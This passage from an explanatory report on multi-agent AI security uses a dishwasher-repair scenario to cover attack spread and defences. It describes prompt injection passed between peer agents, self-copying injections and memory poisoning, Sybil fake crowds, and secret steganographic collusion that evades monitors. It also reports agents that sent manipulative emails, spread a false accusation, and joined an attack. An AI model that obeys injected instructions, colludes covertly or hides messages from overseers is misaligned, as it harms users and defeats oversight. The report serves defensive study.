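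The householder might sign a mandate to pay this firm up to $200 for a dishwasher repair before Friday. If injected text causes her assistant to try to pay $900 or to pay someone else, the payment service can compare the request with the mandate and reject it. The service can't check whether the dishwasher works, so a dishonest firm could still collect $200 for a bad repair. A signed mandate is also useful evidence in a later dispute.

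Asking the principal covers cases that nobody foresaw. A householder knows whether she is expecting a courier, which neither the lock nor the payment service can check. Her answer counts only if the system links it to a particular action. According to Biometric Update, the identity company iProov has published an experimental specification that ties a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable description of the action. If the householder approves opening the door once for robot 7 between ten and eleven, nobody can reuse her approval for a different robot. But proof that she was present and pressed a button doesn't show that she understood the request.

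Frequent prompts make that understanding less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that her assistant handles ten errands a day with 25 actions each, and she spends ten seconds on every prompt. Approving each action would take her about 42 minutes a day. If one action in a thousand were harmful, she would see a bad prompt about once every four days, after approving hundreds of good ones. By then she would probably be tapping "yes" without reading. If the assistant asked only before it released her address, exceeded a mandate or opened the door, she might see at most three prompts per errand, which would take up to five minutes a day.

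With fewer prompts, more actions rely on limits she set in advance, so an error in those limits matters more. That is a reasonable trade-off for low-stakes, reversible actions such as requesting a quotation. Opening a door is different because cancelling the token afterwards doesn't undo the entry.

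## How false instructions and errors spread between agents

A narrow token limits what a deceived agent can do with the lock, but it doesn't stop that agent from passing false instructions to others. Suppose an attacker plants a line in a parts catalogue telling repairers to ask customers for access at any hour of the week. The supplier's agent reads the line and passes it to the repair firm's agent, which passes it to the householder's assistant. The attacker changed only the catalogue, but the request now comes from a firm that the assistant chose and verified.

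### Why an agent may obey its peer

The model has to work out from wording and context which parts of a peer agent's message to act on, as it does with any outside text. This is hard because peers routinely send requests. When the assistant asks the firm's agent to book a visit, the firm's agent is supposed to do it. Developers may also give an agent standing instructions to carry out tasks for other agents.

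An encrypted, authenticated connection doesn't solve this, because it protects messages only in transit. If injected text has taken over the firm's agent, that agent can still use the firm's keys to send hostile text to the assistant through the protected connection.

### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared three ways of getting an agent to install malware on a test computer. In the direct test, a user sent the malicious command to an agent that could use the computer's terminal. In the document test, the researchers hid the command in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and an innocent user asked a question that led the agent to read the document. In the peer test, the agent that read the document couldn't use the terminal, so it passed the command to an agent that could.

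| Who supplied the command | Models that ran it at least once | Share of models | Combinations of model and wording that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 | 94.4% | about 74% |
| A document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% | about 58% |
| A peer agent | 18 of 18 | 100% | about 81% |

The 94.4% and 100% figures differ by one model, Llama 4, which refused the user but obeyed the peer. The scoring raises all three percentages, because a model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 attempts (six wordings, with up to three tries each).

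The last column is more informative because it adds up the paper's results for all 108 combinations of model and wording. Commands from peers worked more often than commands from users, but mainly on models that were good at refusing users. Claude Opus 4 ran the command for two of the six wordings when a user sent it and for five when a peer did. Llama 3.3 instead ran it for all six when a user sent it and for five when a peer did.

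Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to trust between agents, which they describe as the only factor that changed, but two other things changed as well. The receiving agent's standing instructions said that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations". The agent in the middle also passed on the bare command without the surrounding text, such as orders to ignore everything the model knew. That text was an obvious warning sign in the other two tests. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from trusting a peer, but it does show that forwarding can remove the signs that something is wrong.

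The attack's success also depended on the receiving agent's tools. The team gave three of the models only a tool for testing network connections. Commands from users and documents still succeeded, because the models copied the whole malicious text into the tool. In the peer test, all three models copied only the network address and left out the rest, so the attack failed until the team replaced the tool with one that could also launch other programs.

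The researchers built all these applications for the experiment. Most of the agents had full use of a terminal, and the standing instructions contained little about security. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent at a repair firm would obey a hostile supplier.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on models from 2026. Related tests suggest that resistance has improved in some models but remains uneven.

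*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes tests with instructions planted in the material that agents read while working. GPT-5.2 followed these instructions in 132 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them in 119 of those tasks and still finished the legitimate work. The instructions fooled Opus but not GPT-5.2 in only six tasks. When GPT models resisted, they tended to abandon the task. This protects the householder from the injected instruction, but an attacker could then prevent her repair by planting one line of text.

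Opus resisted most overtly harmful instructions in legal work, but it resisted much less often when the same kind of instruction looked like an ordinary step in the workflow. This weakness is likely to matter between agents, since most messages from a peer are such steps. In *AgentAudit* (2026), GPT-5 scored 30, the maximum allowed after a critical failure, on a test with an injection in an email, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90.

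None of these tests involved a peer agent, unlike the experiment described earlier in which agents often broke their permissions even though the software had authenticated every peer.

### Harmful and helpful spread in one trial

The two-week trial in *Agents of Chaos* included unscripted messages between agents. Shapira and colleagues report two cases in which an agent spread something harmful and two in which agents helped each other.

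In the tenth case, a researcher persuaded Ash, one of the Kimi agents, to write a "constitution" with them for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules, including an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. When the researcher asked what day it was, Ash read the document and sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. Ash also removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned.

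Ash shared the constitution with a third agent, Jarvis, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. The published case doesn't record Flux shutting down or Jarvis adopting the rules. The case therefore shows that a hijacked agent can try to spread its instructions, but not that the next agent will follow them.

In the eleventh case, the agent Ash spread a false accusation. A researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a named man was planning to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and worried recipients began asking about the message within minutes. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

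In the ninth case, the agents passed on a useful skill. Doug had learned to download research papers and explained its method to Mira. The method failed at first because Mira's computer had no browser and the website blocked the download. Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked. Doug also explained how its own browser was set up.

The sixteenth case followed from the request to move a file, which Mira had granted and Doug had refused. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the same researcher had approached them both in the same way and warned Mira that this was social engineering. Mira replied that it would stop granting such requests from the researcher.

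The warning and the constitution spread in much the same way, with one agent telling another something that could affect what the other did. An attacker who controlled Doug could have used a false warning to turn Mira against an honest person. But Doug gave a reason that Mira could check, because Mira had received the researcher's requests itself.

Both harmful cases began with a Kimi agent, and both helpful ones involved only Claude agents. These four cases can't show which model is safer, because there are so few of them and each involved a different manipulation. Agents in the trial also refused to spread some attacks. In the twelfth case, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the hidden text and refused to pass it on.

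### How honest errors add up

Errors can also spread without an attacker. Suppose that arranging the repair takes n steps, such as reading the model number, identifying the fault and choosing a part. Each step has a chance e of going wrong, and the steps are independent. The chance that one step goes right is 1 − e, so the chance that they all go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

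1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Even when an agent seems reliable at each step, a job with many steps can often contain a mistake. If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over 50 steps it is about 64%.

The formula doesn't account for how much an error matters or whether anyone corrects it. A wrong part number may lead to a cancelled visit, while a misspelt street name may have no effect. Later agents can catch mistakes. If they immediately catch half of those in the example, the effective error rate falls to 1% and the chance that an error survives falls to about 18%.

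A bigger problem is the assumption that errors are independent. Agents that use the same model or instructions may make the same mistake together. In an extreme case, all 20 steps depend on one misreading that happens 2% of the time. The chance of any error is then only 2%, but when it happens every step is wrong, and asking another agent with the same weakness won't reveal it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the formula that assumes independence as a baseline because shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster.

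Steps can also become less reliable after the first mistake. If one agent identifies the wrong fault, the next may order the wrong part and a third may book a robot with the wrong tools, even though both reason correctly from what they were told. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an analysis of academic trading systems built from agents, points out that isolating compromised agents can't stop harm that spreads without compromising the agents that receive it.

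### When hostile instructions copy themselves

An injected instruction can include an order to pass the instruction on to other agents. Researchers describe this spread with models from epidemiology and call an agent infected once it carries the instruction. The central quantity in these models is the spread number, usually written R₀, which *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) defines as the number of infections expected from introducing a single infected individual. In simple models, an epidemic occurs if R₀ is above 1.

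If an infected agent contacts k others, each contact succeeds with probability p, and a filter stops a share f of the infections that would otherwise occur, then

R₀ = k × p × (1 − f)

If an infected agent contacts five others, with a 30% chance of infecting each and no filter, it infects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. Those infect 2.25 more, and the tenth round adds about 58. A filter that stops half the infections lowers the average per agent to 0.75. Each round is then expected to be smaller than the one before, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.75), or four infected agents including the first. In this example, any filter that stops more than a third of infections makes the spread die out.

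These figures are averages, so individual outbreaks will vary. Even at 1.5, about 32% of outbreaks would end by themselves if each contact succeeded or failed independently, because the first few infected agents might by chance infect no others. But an outbreak that dies out after four agents may still have reached the one that controls the householder's lock.

*AgentWorm* (2026) calculates a similar number by multiplying an agent's active connections by the attack's success rate, but this counts the infections an agent causes in one cycle of messages, not over the whole time it stays infected. The paper's basic scenario clears 5% of infections in each cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. A filter that reduced the number for one cycle to 0.75 would not stop the spread, because each infected agent would add 0.75 infections per cycle while clean-up removed only 0.05.

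### Infection through shared files

A hostile instruction can spread through the files people share, even if their agents never message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of people who each have a private assistant and exchange ordinary files. An assistant reads a file containing a hostile instruction and stores the instruction in its memory. When its user later asks it to write something else, it puts the instruction into the new file, which the next person's assistant then reads. In the main version of the attack, the assistant also sends each new file to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the full instruction. Without the server, the instruction loses parts as assistants summarise and reword it.

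The researchers ran this attack in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants, starting with one poisoned file. All the assistants in a run used the same model.

| Model | Runs in which at least one assistant caught the instruction | Runs in which the chain reached a fourth assistant | Average share of assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 47% |
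| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 98% |

An assistant counted as infected in this table if its memory contained the attacker's goal, even if it had lost the instruction to pass it on. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the Luna assistants and at least 90% of those on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants that were infected early went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others each, on average.

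Individual assistants differed widely from those averages. Over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the next infected file the assistant reads can infect it again.

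These results come from a determined attack. An AI agent under human supervision refined the hostile instruction for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The team stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of the chains were reaching a second assistant. The assistants also ran on OpenClaw, which by default doesn't screen what goes into memory and lets agents send files to any public server.

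Some early signs have appeared outside such simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, though OpenAI saw no effect beyond simulated tools. The paper also cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts that carried injections aimed at AI readers. Neither is evidence of a long chain of infections between agents with different owners.

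### Where the spread number misleads

Using a single spread number means treating all agents as alike, but real networks contain different kinds of agents. Suppose assistants never message other assistants, and repair firms' agents never message other firms' agents. Each infected assistant infects an average of 0.5 firms' agents because it hires few firms, while each infected firm's agent infects four assistants because it has many customers. Testing either group alone would show no spread, but after two steps one infected assistant leads to 0.5 × 4 = 2 infected assistants on average, so the outbreak grows.

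Epidemiologists handle this with a table, or matrix, showing how many agents of each kind an infected agent of another kind infects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to agents and lists its assumptions, including that infected agents act independently and that there are always plenty of uninfected ones. Real fleets violate these assumptions because their agents share servers and credentials, their size is limited, their connections change and their defenders react.

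If one wording works on a particular model, it may work on every agent that runs on that model, so an average success rate of 30% could mean that it almost always works on some agents and almost never on others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the spread number has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be taken from a one-step benchmark.

### The image that infected a simulated million

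*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration of spread between agents, used an image instead of text. It simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In each round, half the agents chose an image from their albums and sent it with a question to a partner, which saved the image. The researchers altered an image so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce harmful text. Each agent that received the image could then pass it on.

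Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The share then changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

β is divided by two because only half the agents ask questions in each round. While the share c is small, it grows if β/2 is greater than γ. A defence therefore eventually eliminates the image if it keeps β at or below 2γ by making infection harder or recovery faster.

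All the agents were simulated chat partners running on LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, two image-reading models that are now old. In a simulation of 256 agents, the infection spread from one album to nearly every agent. The main simulation had a million agents, but to save computation the team started it with 1,024 infected agents instead of one. Nearly all the agents were infected before the 32nd round. According to the paper's formula, starting with one infected agent would have added about 14 rounds if every transfer had succeeded and no agent had recovered.

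The study matters historically because it showed that the time needed to infect the agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. It provides little evidence of how vulnerable current agents are, because Gu and colleagues tailored the image to the models in the simulation, and the agents accepted images from unfamiliar agents chosen at random in every round. Mixing the two models didn't stop the spread, but the researchers had prepared the image to work on both. The written injections they tried for comparison infected no agents.

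### Poisoned knowledge stores

Many agents look up facts in a store of documents. Software searches the store for passages related to the agent's question and puts the best matches into the model's input. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker adds a passage to the store. If several agents share the store, that one passage can reach them all without the attacker sending any of them a message.

Suppose the repair firm's agents share notes on common faults. An attacker adds a false note that a certain error code requires a full day's access to the house. The note has no effect until a customer reports that code, perhaps months later. An agent then retrieves the note and asks the assistant for that access. A false claim can lead a properly working agent to make a harmful request, so the note doesn't have to contain a command.

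An attacker can sometimes poison an agent's memory without having permission to edit it. Some agents save records of past conversations and consult them later, so an attacker can plant a false record by asking carefully chosen questions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an injection success rate of 98.2% for one such attack, MINJA. That figure measures how often the false record got into memory, not how often it later caused harm.

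Delays make poisoning hard to study. In a review of 116 papers published up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks building up over several sessions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* has since measured such delayed spread, but only in its own simulated groups. Developers don't always take simple precautions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found four code releases that wrote to long-term stores without validating the contents. It recommends checking entries before they are saved, quarantining doubtful ones and signing the store. Signing helps against outsiders who alter entries, but not against false entries from someone with permission to write to the store.

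### What the defences cost

*Compositional Threat Analysis* splits the spread number into five factors: how often agents are in contact, how long an infected agent stays active, and the chances that hostile text arrives, takes effect and persists. Because the factors multiply, several weak defences can together be enough to stop the spread. Two defences that each stop a fifth of infections would bring a spread number of 1.5 down to 0.96, provided they don't both miss the same messages.

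**Marking the origin of text** means that software labels each passage as coming from the principal, a peer or a document. The label has to stay attached when an agent summarises or forwards the passage. Otherwise the supplier's planted line would reach the assistant labelled as the repair firm's own request. The label has no effect unless the model or other software acts on it.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a related check, in which a classifier judged whether an instruction entering an assistant's memory seemed to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also four of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions (17%). With so few examples, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. A false alarm might make the householder's assistant forget her request that visitors use the side gate.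 The test also didn't let the attacker rewrite the instruction to get past the classifier.

**Separating data from instructions** goes further by keeping a peer's free text away from the model that can act. The repair firm could send only an arrival time, a robot number and a price. Ordinary software would check that each value had the right form and was within the limits the householder had approved. The message would have no field for an instruction to open the door all week. The experiment with the network tool gives this approach some support, because the receiving models took only the address they needed, though the models made that separation themselves rather than relying on fixed software.

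This restriction reduces flexibility. If the robot finds a second fault, the firm needs a way to explain it, and a free-text field for explanations would bring the risk back. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 10 of the 15 trading systems it examined passed free text between roles, so many designs would have to change. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much less useful work agents from different companies would do without free text.

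**Restricting who may message whom** lowers the number of contacts. Cutting five contacts to three in the earlier example reduces the spread number from 1.5 to 0.9, even if the models don't improve. But it also blocks useful contacts. If a householder's assistant could contact only firms she already knew, it might not find anyone to repair the dishwasher.

More selective restrictions should disrupt less legitimate work. In the file-sharing simulations, a few of the most widely read files caused much of the spread, which suggests screening the most widely read files first. Limiting the assistants to a list of approved outside servers would also have cut them off from the attacker's server. They could still have passed on the instruction from memory, but less accurately. *Share-Borne AI Virus* proposes both restrictions but does not measure how much legitimate work they would disrupt.

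**Independent checking** can catch false facts as well as hostile instructions, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It costs time and money, and agents may stop doing it once a peer seems reliable. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents played a game in which they could pay to verify what a teammate told them. The four most capable of the six models tested checked a consistently reliable teammate about 60% to 85% less than one with no history. An attacker could exploit that by behaving well at first.

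Checking everything didn't work either. The agent that never came to trust its teammates lost in every scenario with an unreliable partner, and 99% of its losses came from the game's penalty for indecision. The game's designers chose the size of that penalty, so the result doesn't show how much a real assistant should check. With the guard from *Agent-Canary-Mas*, described earlier, agents completed slightly fewer tasks under one protocol and many fewer under another.

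A check is also less useful if it relies on the same source as the claim. If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false claims get past both. If they use the same model and always miss the same claims, the second adds nothing. Doug and Mira agreed that nobody had stolen their owner's Discord account, but their agreement added little evidence because both had relied on that account to confirm it.

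The householder's assistant can check a few facts thoroughly. If the repair firm's agent says it needs access all week, the assistant can compare that with the booking the householder approved. If the agent says the robot has left and the door is shut, the assistant can query the lock, which doesn't depend on the robot's sensors or the firm's model.

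## Fake crowds, reputation and collusion among agents

The assistant can check that the door is shut by querying the lock, but it can't query a device to learn whether a repair firm does good work. It might ask the assistants of twenty households that have used the firm. Twenty favourable answers are good evidence unless one person is behind them all, in which case they are worth little.

### Why one attacker can pose as many

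In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) distinguishes an entity, a real participant, from an identity, the name or key under which it appears. Other participants see only identities. An attacker who generates 1,000 key pairs has 1,000 identities, and each will pass a challenge-and-response check because the attacker holds all the private keys. Douceur calls forging multiple identities in this way a Sybil attack. He proves that without a central authority to vouch that each entity has only one identity, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

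Agents make it cheap to create a fake crowd. Each new copy of an agent needs a fresh key, a name and an Agent Card. All the copies can use the same hosted model, so the attacker pays only for the text they generate. He can also give each copy its own character and history, which makes the fakes harder to spot than a hundred accounts posting the same sentence. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker could register thousands of fake agents with forged cards and swamp a vote. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that he could instead take over other people's agents and have them act for him.

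### The price of a majority

Suppose a registry lets its member agents vote on whether to list a repair firm, and 20 honest agents vote against it. An attacker who adds 21 fake agents has 21 of the 41 votes and wins. Counting the votes more carefully doesn't help, so the registry's protection depends on how much it costs to get 21 identities accepted. At $5 each, the attacker can buy the result for $105. That price may be high enough to protect a vote on a minor matter, but not one that decides who gets a $10,000 contract.

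The registry could require computing work instead of a fee. It sends each applicant a random number, and the applicant must find values that, when hashed together with that number, give a result ending in a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single calculation.

Douceur shows two limits to such tests. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can present at least ρ identities (rounded down). If a householder's phone must be able to pass the test in a minute, a server 100 times as fast can pass it 100 times in that minute. Second, the registry has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same machine to pass as one applicant on Monday, another on Tuesday, and so on indefinitely. An open network that agents join every day can hardly test all its members at once. Even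 so, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that resource tests were the most commonly proposed remedy, and that no general solution existed.

### What a fault bound guarantees

A simple majority is often too weak a standard for computers that have to agree on a value, such as whether a booking went through. Some of them may be faulty in arbitrary ways. They may stay silent, lie, or tell different members different things. The classical bound is that a group of n members can reach agreement despite f such faults only if

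n ≥ 3f + 1

The reason is that a member collecting answers can't wait for all n, because the f faulty members may never reply, so it has to decide after n − f answers. But the silent members may be honest with slow connections, in which case f of the answers received may be false. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

By this standard, 20 honest agents can tolerate nine fakes, because the total of 29 is above the required 28. A tenth fake raises the total to 30 but the requirement to 31. An attacker can therefore threaten agreement with ten fakes, fewer than half the 21 needed to win a majority vote.

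The bound assumes that the designers know who the members are and how many could be faulty (f). It also assumes that messages arrive eventually, with no known limit on the delay. (If there is a known limit and members sign their messages, a group can tolerate more faults.) A Sybil attack makes the estimate of f unreliable. If four of 100 participants are attackers and each runs ten identities, they hold 40 of 136 identities, or 29% instead of 4%.

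The assumption that honest members keep following the rules is also less reliable when the members are language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Cui and Du in which agents debated a question. An attacker controlled a minority of the agents, which argued confidently for his answer and drew the other agents towards it. An agent that changes its vote in this way no longer acts as an honest member, even though nobody has broken into it.

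Even when every assumption holds, the bound guarantees only that the honest members agree on a value. If all 20 have read the same false entry in a parts catalogue, they will agree on a false value.

### Copies of one model as witnesses

Suppose three agents vote on whether a dishwasher's pump is broken, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

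3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. Between these extremes, suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all three, and that their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time.

Adding voters helps only with independent errors. If each of 21 voters is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in 700,000 when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they always err together.

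Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they behave more like voters that are always wrong together than like independent voters. Giving them different instructions and adding randomness to their answers reduce the overlap but don't remove it. Models from different companies are a better choice, although they may have learned some of the same mistakes. The orchestrator can also give the agents different evidence. If one agent reads the machine's error code and another examines a recording of the pump, both can still be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

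### A reputation score and how to escape it

Instead of holding a vote, the assistant could look at how a firm has treated earlier customers. One simple reputation score is

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad dealings. The added numbers act like one imaginary dealing of each kind, so a newcomer starts at 1/2, or 0.5. A firm with 18 good dealings and no bad ones has 19/20, or 0.95.

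This score reacts slowly when a firm's conduct changes. If the firm with 0.95 cheats its next customer, its score falls only to 19/21, or about 0.90. It can cheat 18 customers before its score falls to 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. Giving recent dealings more weight would expose it sooner, but would also punish an honest firm more for one bad week.

A cheat can also re-register under a new name. A firm with no good dealings and eight bad ones scores 0.1, but a new name returns it to 0.5. Where names are free, a score below 0.5 therefore harms only a firm that keeps its name. The registry could start newcomers lower, for example by replacing the 2 in the formula with 10. A newcomer would then start at 0.1, so a cheat would gain little by re-registering, but an honest firm with 18 good dealings would score only 0.68.

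Fake agents can also rate each other. If each of 19 fake agents reports one good deal with each of the others, they all get 18 good ratings and a score of 0.95 without having repaired anything. If the registry counted only ratings that come with a payment, the attacker could still move money between his own accounts and lose only the fees. At a fee of $2 per job, the 18 ratings for one account would cost him $36.

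### Deposits, vouching and proof of a unique person

Votes and reputation scores both depend on making it hard to create extra identities. The table compares three ways to do this, using the earlier example of 21 fake voters.

| Requirement for each identity | What the attacker needs for 21 | Honest participants it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| A $100 deposit | $2,100, which he may get back | Small firms with little cash |
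| Three members who vouch for it | Three accepted identities, which vouch for the rest | Newcomers without contacts |
| Proof of a unique person | 21 people who lend or sell their credentials | People without documents, or who don't want to show them |

A deposit deters an attacker only if he expects to lose it. If he gets the $2,100 back after a month, he loses only the interest, which is less than $9 at 5% a year. The deposit therefore works only if someone can prove misconduct, and it is hard to prove that 21 agents have the same owner. Deposits work better against a firm that takes payment and never turns up, because the customer can document that. They also make it expensive to start again under a new name.

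Vouching spreads the work of checking newcomers, but Douceur shows that an attacker with enough accepted identities to meet the vouching requirement can vouch for an unlimited number of others. Penalizing members when a newcomer they vouched for cheats would discourage careless vouching, though the attacker could accept the penalties as part of the attack.

Some older defences looked for fakes in the pattern of links between accounts, on the theory that fakes would link mostly to each other and rarely to real people. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined over 660,000 fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren and found that few had links to other fakes and most blended in among ordinary users. A fake agent that does a few real jobs could blend in the same way.

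An authority can verify that each participant is a unique person by checking a passport or a physical feature and making sure that nobody enrols twice. This comes closest to what Douceur says is necessary, but it requires everyone to trust the authority. It also doesn't limit how many agents each person runs, so a registry that uses it has to count one vote per principal. Companies need a different check, and a fraudster can register several companies.

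For references about a repair firm, the registry could accept one rating from each verified person who paid for a repair.

### What Moltbook's account numbers count

Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows that the number of accounts can mean little when identities are free. It opened in January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote, and accounts collect points called karma. Moltbook at one time claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

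The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, which let it compare accounts with owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register or check that an "agent" was an AI rather than a person with a script. There may be fewer than 17,000 independent people behind the agents, because one person could have held several owner accounts.

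Most of the registered agents were inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of the total, had posted or commented. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for 40 days. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% did nothing in the last two days. Two days is a short cutoff, so the figure includes some agents that visited only occasionally.

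Telling agents from people is harder. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to do this from the timing of posts, since agents on a schedule tend to post at regular intervals. Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% were so irregular that Li inferred human prompting. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents were also irregular, because they acted in rapid bursts typical of scripts. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence that a person was involved.

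Li also found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li takes this as evidence of a single operator, but the paper's own text analysis found the comments unusually varied, which is evidence against that. The timing is stronger evidence of coordination than of who was behind it.

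Karma was no better a guide to whom to trust. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the account with the most karma had 235,000 points and four posts, and karma had almost no correlation with follower count (0.001). *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 and presents it as a sign that agents trust peers with good records. Neither figure shows whether popular agents were reliable, because both only compare two kinds of popularity.

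### Free-riding

A genuine, separate agent may still leave the work to others. Suppose the agents of ten repair firms share a database of faults. Each entry costs $5 to prepare and is worth $1 to each of the ten firms. If every firm adds one entry, each gets $10 of value for $5, a net gain of $5. A firm that adds nothing while the other nine contribute has a net gain of $9. But if all ten firms hold back for this reason, the database stays empty.

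Free-riding also weakens votes. If one of three agents copies another's answer instead of examining the dishwasher, the three votes contain only two opinions. An orchestrator can prevent this copying by making each agent commit to its answer before seeing the others. Each agent sends one hash of its answer combined with a secret random number, then reveals both once all the hashes have arrived. Agents can still guess, or agree on an answer beforehand.

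Paying for activity makes the problem worse because activity is easy to fake. On Moltbook, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and a classifier that Zerhoudi and colleagues used found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. An orchestrator gets better value by paying for results it can check, such as a correct part number.

### Open and secret collusion

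Colluding agents can have different owners, so requiring proof that a unique person is behind each agent doesn't stop them. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, agents hide the coordination in messages that look innocent, a technique known as steganography.

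Motwani and colleagues use a model to explain why colluding agents benefit from secrecy. Suppose two repair firms' agents each earn $100 by competing and $150 by agreeing to quote high prices, and that each pays an $80 fine if they are caught. Colluding openly leaves each with $70, which is less than they would earn by competing. If the chance of detection is p, each agent's expected earnings from collusion are 150 − 80p, which is more than $100 as long as p is below 62.5%. A $500 fine would lower that threshold to 10%. The researchers stress that optimising an agent for a badly chosen goal could produce the same behaviour without any intent to deceive.

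Two agents could hide a message by agreeing that one harmless greeting means "raise the price" and another means "hold it". If they share a secret key, more advanced methods can choose words so that the text has exactly the same statistics as innocent text, and a monitor that reads it can't detect the message. Software that reworded everything the agents send would destroy a signal in the greeting, but not one in the meaning, such as which repair date an agent offers first. Motwani and colleagues found that rewording often made agents worse at their tasks.

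They judged the models of 2024 to have limited ability at this, with GPT-4 clearly ahead of earlier ones, but that result is weak evidence about models in use now. Research has since moved towards detection, and *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) addresses hidden coordination between agents with different principals. The AI evaluation organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An orchestrator therefore shouldn't assume that agents' reports are independent just because their designers meant to keep them apart.

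Agents may also collude without sending messages. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to collude without a way to communicate. Monitoring messages can't catch this, but comparing prices might. The householder's assistant can check the quotes against the manufacturer's price list, or ask a firm from another town for a quote, as long as that firm isn't one of the first two under a new name.

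## How commands become movement, and how they are hijacked

Once the assistant has compared the quotes and booked a firm, the job depends on a robot moving safely around the householder's kitchen. Several stages of software turn the firm's written order into movement. An attacker who influences an early stage can make a properly working robot do harm.

### From an order to a moving arm

Suppose the firm's agent orders the robot to replace the dishwasher's drain pump. The robot works through six stages:

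1. It receives the request as text, or as speech that software converts to text.
2. Its cameras and depth sensors record the kitchen, and software locates objects such as the handle of the dishwasher door.
3. A language model breaks the job into a plan, such as opening the door, pulling out the lower rack and removing the filter.
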